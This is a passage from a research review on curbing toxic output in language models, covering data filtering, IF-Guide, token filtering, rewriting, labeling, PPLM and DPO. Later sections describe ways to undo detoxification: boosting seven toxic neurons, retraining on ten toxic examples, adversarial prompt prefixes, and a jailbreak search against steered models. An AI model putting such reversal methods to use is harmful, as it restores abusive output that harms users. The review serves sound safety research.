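Perspective's documentation suggested filtering thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Longpre and colleagues tested five thresholds by pretraining a separate model on each filtered version of C4. They also tested what they call an inverse filter by training a model on C4 without its least toxic documents. The table shows relative changes in question answering and toxicity recognition, along with the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

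| Documents removed | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity recognition | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 41.8% | 84.6% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 41.9% | 84.3% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | 34.8% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
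| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | 19.8% | 55.0% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | 49.6% | 87.8% |

Removing the documents that the classifier scored above 0.95 had almost no effect on toxic output, although these should include the most blatant abuse. Toxic output fell substantially only when the filter also removed documents with lower scores. A small set of extremely abusive pages therefore can't be the main source of toxic output.

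The strictest filter more than halved toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, but reduced it by only about a third on toxic ones. Filtering may help less on toxic prompts because they give the model examples of the language that the filter removed from its training data.

Filtering reduced question-answering performance slightly. Each figure comes from a single model, so any one loss could be due to chance, but the losses grow steadily as the threshold falls, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that pattern.

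Longpre and colleagues point out that the loss might come from having less data, regardless of which text the filter removed. All the models apparently trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models would have read as much text as the others, but with less variety and more repetition. Training a model on C4 with a random 39% removed would have tested this, but the published results don't include such a model. The amount of data can't be the only factor, because question answering improved with the inverse filter, which also removed text.

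The recognition scores measure how reliably each model ranked toxic texts above harmless ones after further training on labeled text. The strictest filter lowered scores most on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. Scores on its two test sets fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points out of 100, while scores on the other two collections fell by less than 2 points. The model could still recognize most abuse but had more trouble with difficult cases. The model trained with the inverse filter had the best recognition scores on every test in this comparison, but it also produced the most toxic output.

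Filtering worked less well on the Pile. A threshold of 0.3 kept about the same share of the data (60%), but toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from roughly 45% to 31.4%. The Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's. If Perspective scored only the beginning of each document, more toxic passages would have survived in the Pile, but this explanation is a guess.

### Quality filters

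Developers also filter for quality, usually by keeping pages that resemble text they consider good. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with the quality classifier they had used to audit it, which Google also used for PaLM. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5%. When the filter removed more than half the data, question answering was still 0.7% better than with no filter.

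The same filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11% on the combined measure. Toxic documents in C4 tend to have higher quality scores than harmless ones, so removing low-quality text leaves a larger share of toxic text. But this can't be the whole explanation, since removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, by about 10%.

The increase may also be smaller than it looks, because the comparison uses the less toxic of the paper's two results for unfiltered C4. Against the other result, the increases are between 3% and 6%. A modest increase is still likely, because on non-toxic prompts the unfiltered model scored 41.8% both times and all the quality-filtered models scored at least 44%.

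Quality filters also improved toxicity recognition by up to 1.8%. According to the caption of the results table, recognition got worse, but the numbers in the table show a gain for all but the mildest filter. A developer who wants both good text and a less toxic model therefore can't rely on a quality filter to reduce toxicity.

### IF-Guide: penalizing the tokens that cause toxic output

Coalson and colleagues tried to find the tokens that make a model produce abuse, which may differ from the text that a toxicity classifier flags as abusive. They first tried deleting the most influential documents, which worked poorly, and then used influence functions to find these tokens.

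Their improved method, IF-Guide, scores tokens instead of documents and trains the model to avoid the worst ones:

1. Take about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic pairs of prompts and continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, and keep other prompts aside for testing.
2. For each group, calculate the average gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make those continuations more likely. Subtract the non-toxic gradient from the toxic one. This removes much of what the two groups share, such as punctuation and common words.
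3. Score each token in the training data by how far learning to predict it would move the model in the remaining direction.
4. Mark the top 1% of scores as suspicious. Starting with the documents that have the most and the highest suspicious scores, select those tokens and one neighbor on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of the training data.
5. Train a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

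The score in step 3 for token j of document i is

Sᵢⱼ = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢⱼ; θ)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the two average gradients. As in the earlier influence formula, θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the training loss and H for its curvature matrix. (The paper drops the minus sign partway through its derivation, apparently by mistake.)

For a document with a set T of selected tokens, the loss in step 5 is

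Loss = −Σ log p(xⱼ) for tokens outside T + λ × Σ log p(xⱼ) for tokens in T

where p(xⱼ) is the probability that the model gives to token j after reading the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss. The first sum therefore pushes the probability of ordinary tokens up, as in normal pretraining, and the second pushes the probability of selected tokens down. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the team used 1. At higher values the models broke down and repeated tokens endlessly. The formula suggests why: log p has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing its loss by making the selected tokens ever less likely instead of learning to predict the others.

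### How IF-Guide compares with ordinary filters

Coalson and colleagues ran the most direct filtering experiment on a Reddit-linked corpus, since they trained their models on OpenWebText. They compared IF-Guide with a word-list filter and a filter that removed text scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. They replaced the removed text with clean text so that every model had the same amount of data. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a research model with about a billion parameters.

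| Training data | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.591 | 0.335 | 0.848 | 18.74 |
| Word filter | 0.448 | 0.260 | 0.637 | 18.48 |
| Classifier filter | 0.357 | 0.201 | 0.513 | 18.58 |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 22.22 |

Toxicity probability understates how much the ordinary filters reduced toxic output, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count against a model. If every prompt carried the same risk, the figures for all prompts would mean that about 3.5% of continuations were toxic without a filter, 1.8% with the classifier filter and 0.3% with IF-Guide. On this assumption, the classifier filter roughly halved the number of toxic continuations.

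The two ordinary filters also slightly improved perplexity, but the team measured it only on non-toxic text, which favors the filters. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 49.8% with the word filter and 49.1% with the classifier filter. Replacing the discarded text seems to keep most of the losses small, which is some evidence that having less data contributed to the losses in Longpre and colleagues' experiment.

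IF-Guide made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's perplexity was 22.22, worse than the 20.80 of an unfiltered Pythia model less than half its size. Perplexity rose much less in the smallest model (from 25.84 to 26.77) and more in Llama-3.2-1B (from 17.83 to 23.01). Coalson and colleagues attribute the greater damage in larger models to the small amount of training data and expect IF-Guide to scale well, but they didn't test this.

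The experiment also relied too heavily on Detoxify. The team used this classifier to choose the text for the classifier filter to remove, to pick the toxic and non-toxic examples for IF-Guide, and to score the final output, which probably exaggerates the improvement. When the team rescored the output with a classifier trained to detect implied hostility, IF-Guide still did much better than the filters, but its reduction in toxicity probability shrank from 89% to 59%, and the classifier filter's shrank from 40% to 27%.

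IF-Guide also works on prompts that don't come from OpenWebText. On AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers, it reduced Pythia-1B's toxicity probability from 0.474 to 0.076, compared with 0.251 for the classifier filter. On BOLD, a set of sentence openings for measuring bias, it reduced the probability from 0.186 to 0.054, compared with 0.100 for the filter.

A more serious weakness is that the results depend heavily on how many neighboring tokens the team selected on each side of a suspicious token. With one neighbor on each side, Pythia-410M had a toxicity probability of about 0.09, compared with 0.43 with no neighbors and 0.45 with two on each side. The team suggests that two neighbors bring in too much harmless text. A developer with a different corpus might have to search for a good setting again, training another model for each attempt.

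Computing time is another obstacle. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The team cut this to 7.5 hours by speeding up the calculations and using a smaller model, Pythia-160M, instead. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 processor-hours, which a large company could easily afford. But the largest model in the experiments had 2.8 billion parameters, and scoring with a small model may not find the right tokens for a much larger one. Coalson and colleagues do not yet consider the method practical for commercial models.

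### Leaving out single tokens

If λ is 0, IF-Guide becomes a token filter. The small number of tokens it selects stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. On Pythia-410M, this reduced toxicity probability from 0.575 to about 0.26, compared with 0.334 for the classifier filter, which removes whole documents. The penalty also accounted for a large part of IF-Guide's effect, lowering the probability further to about 0.09.

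The most thorough study of token filtering concerns medical knowledge instead of toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They used the internal features of a larger model to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

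One study tested two ways of filtering medical tokens out of training data. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the sentences.

For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, but their results in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably change.

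This is strong evidence that token filters can remove a subject, but toxicity is harder to locate because it depends more on context. "Catheter" is a medical term almost anywhere, while "rats" is harmless in most sentences and hateful in some. A classifier that uses the words on both sides of a token, as Rathi and Radford's does, could catch some of these cases. Nobody appears to have tested their method on toxicity, so the best evidence that token filtering works against it is still the IF-Guide result with λ set to 0.

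### Rewriting toxic text

Instead of deleting a toxic passage, a developer can have a language model rewrite it. This could preserve the facts in an angry article while removing the insults. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. They train a small model on hate speech, so that it favors hateful words.
2. A larger model, with instructions to keep the meaning, rewrites each toxic text. At each step, the system lowers the scores of the words that the hateful model favors most strongly compared with the larger model. The more the two models disagree, the more words it suppresses, and the more strongly.
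3. The larger model writes several versions. The system picks the one with the best combination of a low Detoxify score and similarity in meaning to the original.

Further training on the rewritten texts lowered the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, from 0.54 to 0.18 on the types of hate speech that the data covered. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.42, which is the result for two competing methods.) On hostility toward disabled people, which the data didn't cover, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Most of the improvement came from suppressing hateful words during rewriting. When the larger model rewrote the texts using instructions alone, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell only to 0.48.

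The model's writing got worse, with perplexity rising from 17.53 to 21.45 and the variety of word pairs in its output falling by about half. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by one point to 30.8%, but guessing would give about 25%, so the test is a poor measure of lost knowledge in a model this weak.

The experiment also differs from filtering a pretraining corpus because Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and gave it to models already trained on unfiltered web text. They argue that developers could use rewritten text for pretraining too, but they didn't test this. This experiment, too, used Detoxify both to select the training text and to evaluate the result.

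Preserving meaning is also a problem when the text is hate speech. If the original demands that a religious minority leave the country, a faithful rewrite makes the same demand politely. A classifier that relies mainly on tone will accept it, and the model will learn the hateful claim in polite language. Rewriting makes more sense for a news story or product review that contains incidental abuse.

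### Labeling toxic text

A developer can also keep toxic text and label it as toxic. The model then learns what abuse looks like, but it also learns to associate abuse with the label. At generation time, the developer puts a non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia tested adding instructions about toxicity to training text, using a mixture of 15 datasets that included OpenWebText2. They cut the text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. Only 4.1% of the samples scored above 0.5. They began most of these with an instruction, such as a request to complete the text in a toxic manner. They added the opposite instruction to most samples that scored below 0.1, and left about 65% of all samples without an instruction.

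When the researchers put a non-toxic instruction before each test prompt, toxicity probability fell by 61% on average across four models. Filtering out the samples above 0.5 and replacing them with harmless ones reduced it by only 17%. The labeled models also detected offensive text slightly better than unlabeled ones, so labeling avoided the loss of detection ability that Longpre and colleagues found with filtering.

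The benefit depends heavily on the instruction. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, apparently only about 7%, which is less than filtering achieved. The models were also trained to write toxic text on request. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the non-toxic instruction to every prompt, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out or ask for the opposite.

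The labels may also have been less accurate than the researchers thought. They believed Perspective could score about 4,000 tokens at once. If it scored only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues found, the label on a long sample describes only its opening. More accurate labels might therefore work even better.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, placing a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its Detoxify score. Text generated from the "good" marker alone had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Detoxify supplied both the labels and the final scores, so some of this thirteenfold reduction may reflect biases in the classifier.

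The researchers compared the markers with several alternatives, including filtering and a penalty based on log(1 − p). Unlike IF-Guide's penalty, this one does not grow without limit, because it approaches zero as a toxic token's probability p does. For toxicity, the markers gave the best balance between cleaner output and similarity to GPT-3, which the researchers used as a rough measure of general ability. Models that saw the markers only late in training remained more toxic than those that saw them from the start.

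### Why filtering works better on knowledge than on toxicity

Filtering can thoroughly remove some kinds of specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter looked for technical terms and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The models did poorly on questions about the subject but showed no loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

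Results for toxic and generally harmful text are much less encouraging. *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, found that models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on the same models. The filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting harmful further training, and prompts containing several examples of bad behavior still worked on them.

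O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the model needs to learn. Technical facts are precise, and only a small share of documents contain them. A model that has never read how to carry out a laboratory procedure can't easily work it out from other text. Toxicity is a behavioral tendency that requires no precise knowledge. A model can pick up insults from novels, angry sentences from sports reports and the names of minorities from encyclopedias, then combine them when prompted.

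Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for why filtering can make abuse harder to recognize but doesn't prevent a model from refusing medical questions. A model trained without medical text can learn to refuse these questions because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. To recognize abuse, a model has to distinguish toxic from harmless uses of words it already knows. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones at a finer distinction within medicine, between neurology and infectious disease.

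The experiments on toxicity fit these explanations. Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of C4, and the model still produced toxic text for a fifth of non-toxic prompts. IF-Guide went further, but even its models still seem to have learned abusive language. Coalson and colleagues identified a direction in the model's internal activity that separated toxic from non-toxic prompts. When they pushed the activity the opposite way along it, toxicity probability rose to 1.0. They interpret the direction as one that actively suppresses toxic text, which suggests that the model had learned to suppress it.

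O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between knowledge and toxicity is still only a hypothesis, and it isn't absolute. Their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, much as models trained on cleaner text still respond to toxic prompts with toxic text. The filters also differed in accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues could accept removing too much, because technical terms rarely appear outside their subject. An equally cautious toxicity filter would have to discard a large part of ordinary writing, including much of the fiction and news.

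## Detoxifying a model after pretraining

Once a model has learned to write toxic text, it is too late to filter its training data, so developers must train it further or change how it generates text. Gehman and colleagues tried both approaches on GPT-2 in 2020. A common approach now is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse texts. This makes toxic output rarer, but the model still seems able to produce it. Some researchers argue that developers should keep toxic text in the pretraining data, because a model that represents toxicity clearly may be easier to correct later.

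### Experiments on GPT-2

Two of the methods that Gehman and colleagues tried involve further training. For the simplest, they trained GPT-2 for three more passes on the 2% of OpenWebText documents with the lowest toxicity scores, about 152,000 documents that all scored 0.032 or less. They trained another copy on the most toxic 2% for comparison.

The other training method uses control tokens. The team put a toxic or non-toxic marker before each document in a random sample of about the same size and trained GPT-2 on the result. They placed the non-toxic marker before every test prompt.

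The remaining methods leave GPT-2's parameters alone and change how it picks words. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. To ban words, the team set the probability of everything on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. To shift word probabilities, they first learned from the toxic and non-toxic documents how strongly each token goes with non-toxic text, then adjusted its logit:

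new logit = old logit + 3 × (the token's association with non-toxic text)

Adding 1 to a token's logit makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

PPLM ("plug and play language models") changes a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes before choosing each token. A small classifier uses these numbers to estimate how likely the text is to be toxic. PPLM calculates which small change to the hidden states would lower that estimate, makes the change, and repeats this several times before the model picks a token.

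The table shows each method's toxicity probability and, in the last column, its perplexity on held-out WebText pages. The team did not report perplexity for banned words or PPLM.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 18.04 |
| Further training on the least toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 18.57 |
| Further training on the most toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 18.53 |
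| Control tokens | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 18.91 |
| Shifted word probabilities | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 19.00 |
| Banned words | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 | – |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 | – |

Further training on the least toxic text halved toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and raised average perplexity by only 3%. If every prompt carried the same risk, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 2.6% to about 1%. Training on the most toxic text would have raised it to 5.7%. As in several of the filtering experiments, the same classifier chose the documents and scored the output, which may exaggerate the improvement. Perplexity can also rise by more than the average on some kinds of writing, such as minority dialects.

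Control tokens did surprisingly little to reduce toxicity, given how well similar labels worked during pretraining in experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues. One likely reason is that only about 2% of OpenWebText is toxic, so a random sample of 152,000 documents would have included only about 3,000 marked toxic. GPT-2 also wasn't trained on any markers until after pretraining.

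Banning words had little effect either, probably because, like a word-list filter, it misses insults made of ordinary words.

### PPLM's low scores

PPLM has the lowest figures in the table, but they aren't directly comparable with the others. It took 14 seconds per output, against 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2, so generating 25 outputs for each of 100,000 prompts would have taken over a year on one processor. PPLM therefore generated only 10 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, which gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic.

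If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 outputs would become 0.37 over 25:

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) ≈ 0.37

If some prompts are riskier than others, the figure would be somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37. Further training scored 0.23, within that range, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better on non-toxic prompts.

The PPLM setup differed in other ways too. The team used a version of GPT-2 nearly three times as large and let it choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step. That restriction can exclude unlikely insults even without PPLM.

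Researchers are still developing methods that work during generation. Saglam and Kalogerias adjust only the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Their program tries small changes to the embeddings, scores the resulting text with a toxicity classifier, moves the embeddings in a direction that lowers the score, and stops once the score is below 0.5. The method needs no training, but it has to generate text repeatedly. It could also produce toxic text that the classifier wrongly scores as acceptable.

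*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The method selects a small set of heads that seem to cause toxic output, then either adjusts their activity during generation or retrains the model, targeting those heads. It reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods, a fairly small gain.

### Training on preferences

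Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a popular form of preference training. The developer collects prompts that each have a preferred continuation and a rejected one. For detoxification, the preferred continuation is harmless and the rejected one is toxic. DPO trains the model to lower this loss:

Loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred continuation and y₋ the rejected one. The model in training assigns a continuation the probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it π₀. σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original.

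The two models are identical at first, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. Because the loss depends on changes from the original model, training can reduce toxic output without rebuilding the whole model.

Developers don't always need people to write the pairs. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, each pair contains an original sentence and a rewrite, and the rewrite is the preferred text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. They used GPT-2's ordinary continuation as the preferred text and produced the rejected text by running PPLM in reverse to steer GPT-2 toward toxicity.

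Training on about 6,000 of these pairs was enough to reduce GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.34. The toxicity figures are averages, so they can't be compared with the toxicity probabilities from the 2020 experiments.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that promote toxic words. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons that read its current hidden state, x, and add something to it. The combined contribution of the neurons in a layer is

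Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The key vector kᵢ determines which hidden states activate neuron i, and the activation mᵢ measures how strongly the neuron responds. The neuron adds the value vector vᵢ, which can make certain words more likely.

To find the toxic neurons, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, on a large set of labeled comments. The probe learned a direction that separated toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy. Some neurons had value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction. One of these vectors promoted words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", while others promoted obscenities.

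DPO barely changed these value vectors. Instead, many tiny changes across the model shifted its hidden states so that they activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic mechanisms without removing them.

They tested this by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons respond more strongly. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 neurons in total, but changing these seven raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed almost the same. In the published version, Lee and colleagues report the same overall finding for Llama 2 7B.

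This test shows that the model could still produce toxic text, but it is weaker evidence of how DPO had prevented it from doing so. A tenfold boost to neurons that promote insults might make almost any model more toxic, whether or not DPO had worked by making those neurons less active.

### Disagreement about the mechanism

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation more directly on GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model with DPO, recorded the activations of its toxic neurons, and copied those activations into the original model, changing nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

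It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The original explanation therefore worked best for GPT-2, the model on which researchers had developed it, but even there it left most of the reduction unexplained.

The rest came from small changes across the network. DPO moved slightly more than half of the neurons away from the toxic direction and the others toward it, which reduced toxicity overall. When the team copied the new activations of all the neurons that had moved away into the original models, those models became about as non-toxic as the DPO versions, or more so. This shows that the effect is spread widely, though the result is not very surprising, because the team had selected more than half of all neurons for moving the right way.

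Yang and colleagues still agree that DPO leaves the toxic abilities in place. They describe these abilities as thinly masked and suggest that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring them back.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *D-STEER*. They argue that DPO nudges a model's internal activity along a small number of directions without rewriting what the model has learned. This is compatible with changes to nearly every neuron, because many neurons can each add a little to the same direction.

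### Attempts to erase toxicity

If DPO leaves toxic abilities in place, a little further training should bring them back. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by retraining detoxified models on ten toxic examples. A separate attack used an automated search for text that, when placed before a prompt, would push the model's hidden states back toward those of the original model.

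They compared DPO with their own method, REPO, which is designed to erase the difference between toxic and harmless text inside the model. A small classifier learns to predict from the hidden state at each token whether the continuation is toxic. Training changes the model to make this prediction harder, while a second term in the loss keeps predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

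The table shows average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and method | Original model | After detoxification | After retraining on ten toxic examples | With attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 |

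Retraining GPT-2 on ten toxic examples undid 46% of the toxicity reduction from DPO, and the attack text made it more toxic than the original model. In Gemma, retraining undid 25% of the reduction, and the attack text had little effect. DPO is therefore easier to undo in some models than in others, and experiments on GPT-2 may exaggerate the problem.

REPO resisted both attacks better than DPO. But retraining still undid 29% of its toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and 15% in Gemma, so "erasure" overstates what it achieves.

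These attacks require access to the model's parameters. Ordinary users of a company's chatbot don't have that, but anyone can retrain a model that its developer has released for download.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Li and colleagues start from the finding that later training bypasses toxicity instead of removing it. They argue that if a model will learn about toxicity anyway, it should learn the concept well enough for developers to find and suppress it accurately. They compare a model trained on clean text to a person who says offensive things without realizing it. Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text also makes models worse at recognizing abuse.

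Their more technical argument concerns features, which are properties of the text that a model represents internally, such as its language or its tone. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

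Each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is independent of all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another feature. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informality, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from informality, which could damage harmless text.

Some overlap is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement must be at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). A model could separate common features more than rare ones, so if toxic text is rare in the training data, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for unrelated features.

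Li and colleagues tested this idea in a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features, where the formula gives a minimum of 0.43. The features were sequences of symbols from three artificial sources. When one source supplied little data, its features were more entangled than those from the other two. Adding data from that source reduced their entanglement to nearly the others' average of about 0.8.

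The team then pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, with posts from the forum 4chan making up 0% to 25% of the training data. They kept the amount of C4 constant as they added 4chan posts, and trained each version twice. A moderate amount of 4chan text did not reduce general ability. At equal training length, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.1% with 10%.

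Toxicity also became easier to detect inside the model. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head to recognize toxic statements. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without any, and more of them reached high accuracy.

This matters for steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The team chose 30 attention heads whose probes were accurate and shifted the heads' activity away from the toxic direction at three strengths. They also tried a polite instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and DPO.

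The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of 3,000 prompts from each test set. The loss measures how badly the model predicts pages from OpenWebText. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 0% | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
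| Polite instruction | 10% | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
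| DPO | 0% | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was much more toxic than the clean model. But under every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. After DPO, its RealToxicityPrompts score was less than half the clean model's. The benefit of DPO was largest at 10% to 15% 4chan text and shrank at 20%, so the argument supports adding only a limited amount of toxic text.

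### How well the case holds up

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the one trained with toxic data, because the same setting damages that model more. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23 (a perplexity of about 25) with 4chan text in the training data, but only to 2.88 (about 18) without it.

At nearly equal loss, the 4chan model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts is smaller. With medium steering, it scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. With weaker steering, the 4chan model scored 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached about the same score only at a higher loss of 2.72. The difference on ToxiGen is much clearer. In the pair with the higher losses, the 4chan model scored 8.19 and the clean model 19.82. ToxiGen's statements about minorities may resemble hateful 4chan posts more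 closely than news sentences from OpenWebText do.

The DPO result is harder to dismiss, since the losses were almost the same and the toxicity scores were far apart. But Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse answers, rather than pairs chosen to reduce toxicity. It hardly helped the clean model, whose toxicity score fell only from 31.15 to 29.67. Lee and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's score with pairs designed to reduce toxicity. A developer who wanted to detoxify a clean model would probably use such pairs, which Li and colleagues did not test.

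The evidence for the proposed explanation is also incomplete. The researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny model. In the larger ones, they measured how accurately probes could detect toxicity, but a direction that is easy to detect may still overlap with others. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to recognize 4chan's style, and the later treatments suppressed that style along with the toxicity. This could explain much of the improvement, though it doesn't obviously explain why the treated models became less toxic than clean ones.

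Li and colleagues also tested whether attackers could make the models comply with 200 harmful requests, using a program that searches for text that will make a model comply. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model. This gap could be due to chance. The steering had also damaged the 4chan model's language more than the clean model's, so some attacks on it may have failed only because it wrote too poorly to give a harmful answer.

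The team also did not retrain the treated models on toxic examples, as Sepahvand and colleagues later did with theirs. This leaves an important gap in the case for keeping toxic text, because if DPO only masks what a model has learned, someone who undid it might recover a more toxic model than they could have made from clean data. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can accept that risk more easily than one that releases them.

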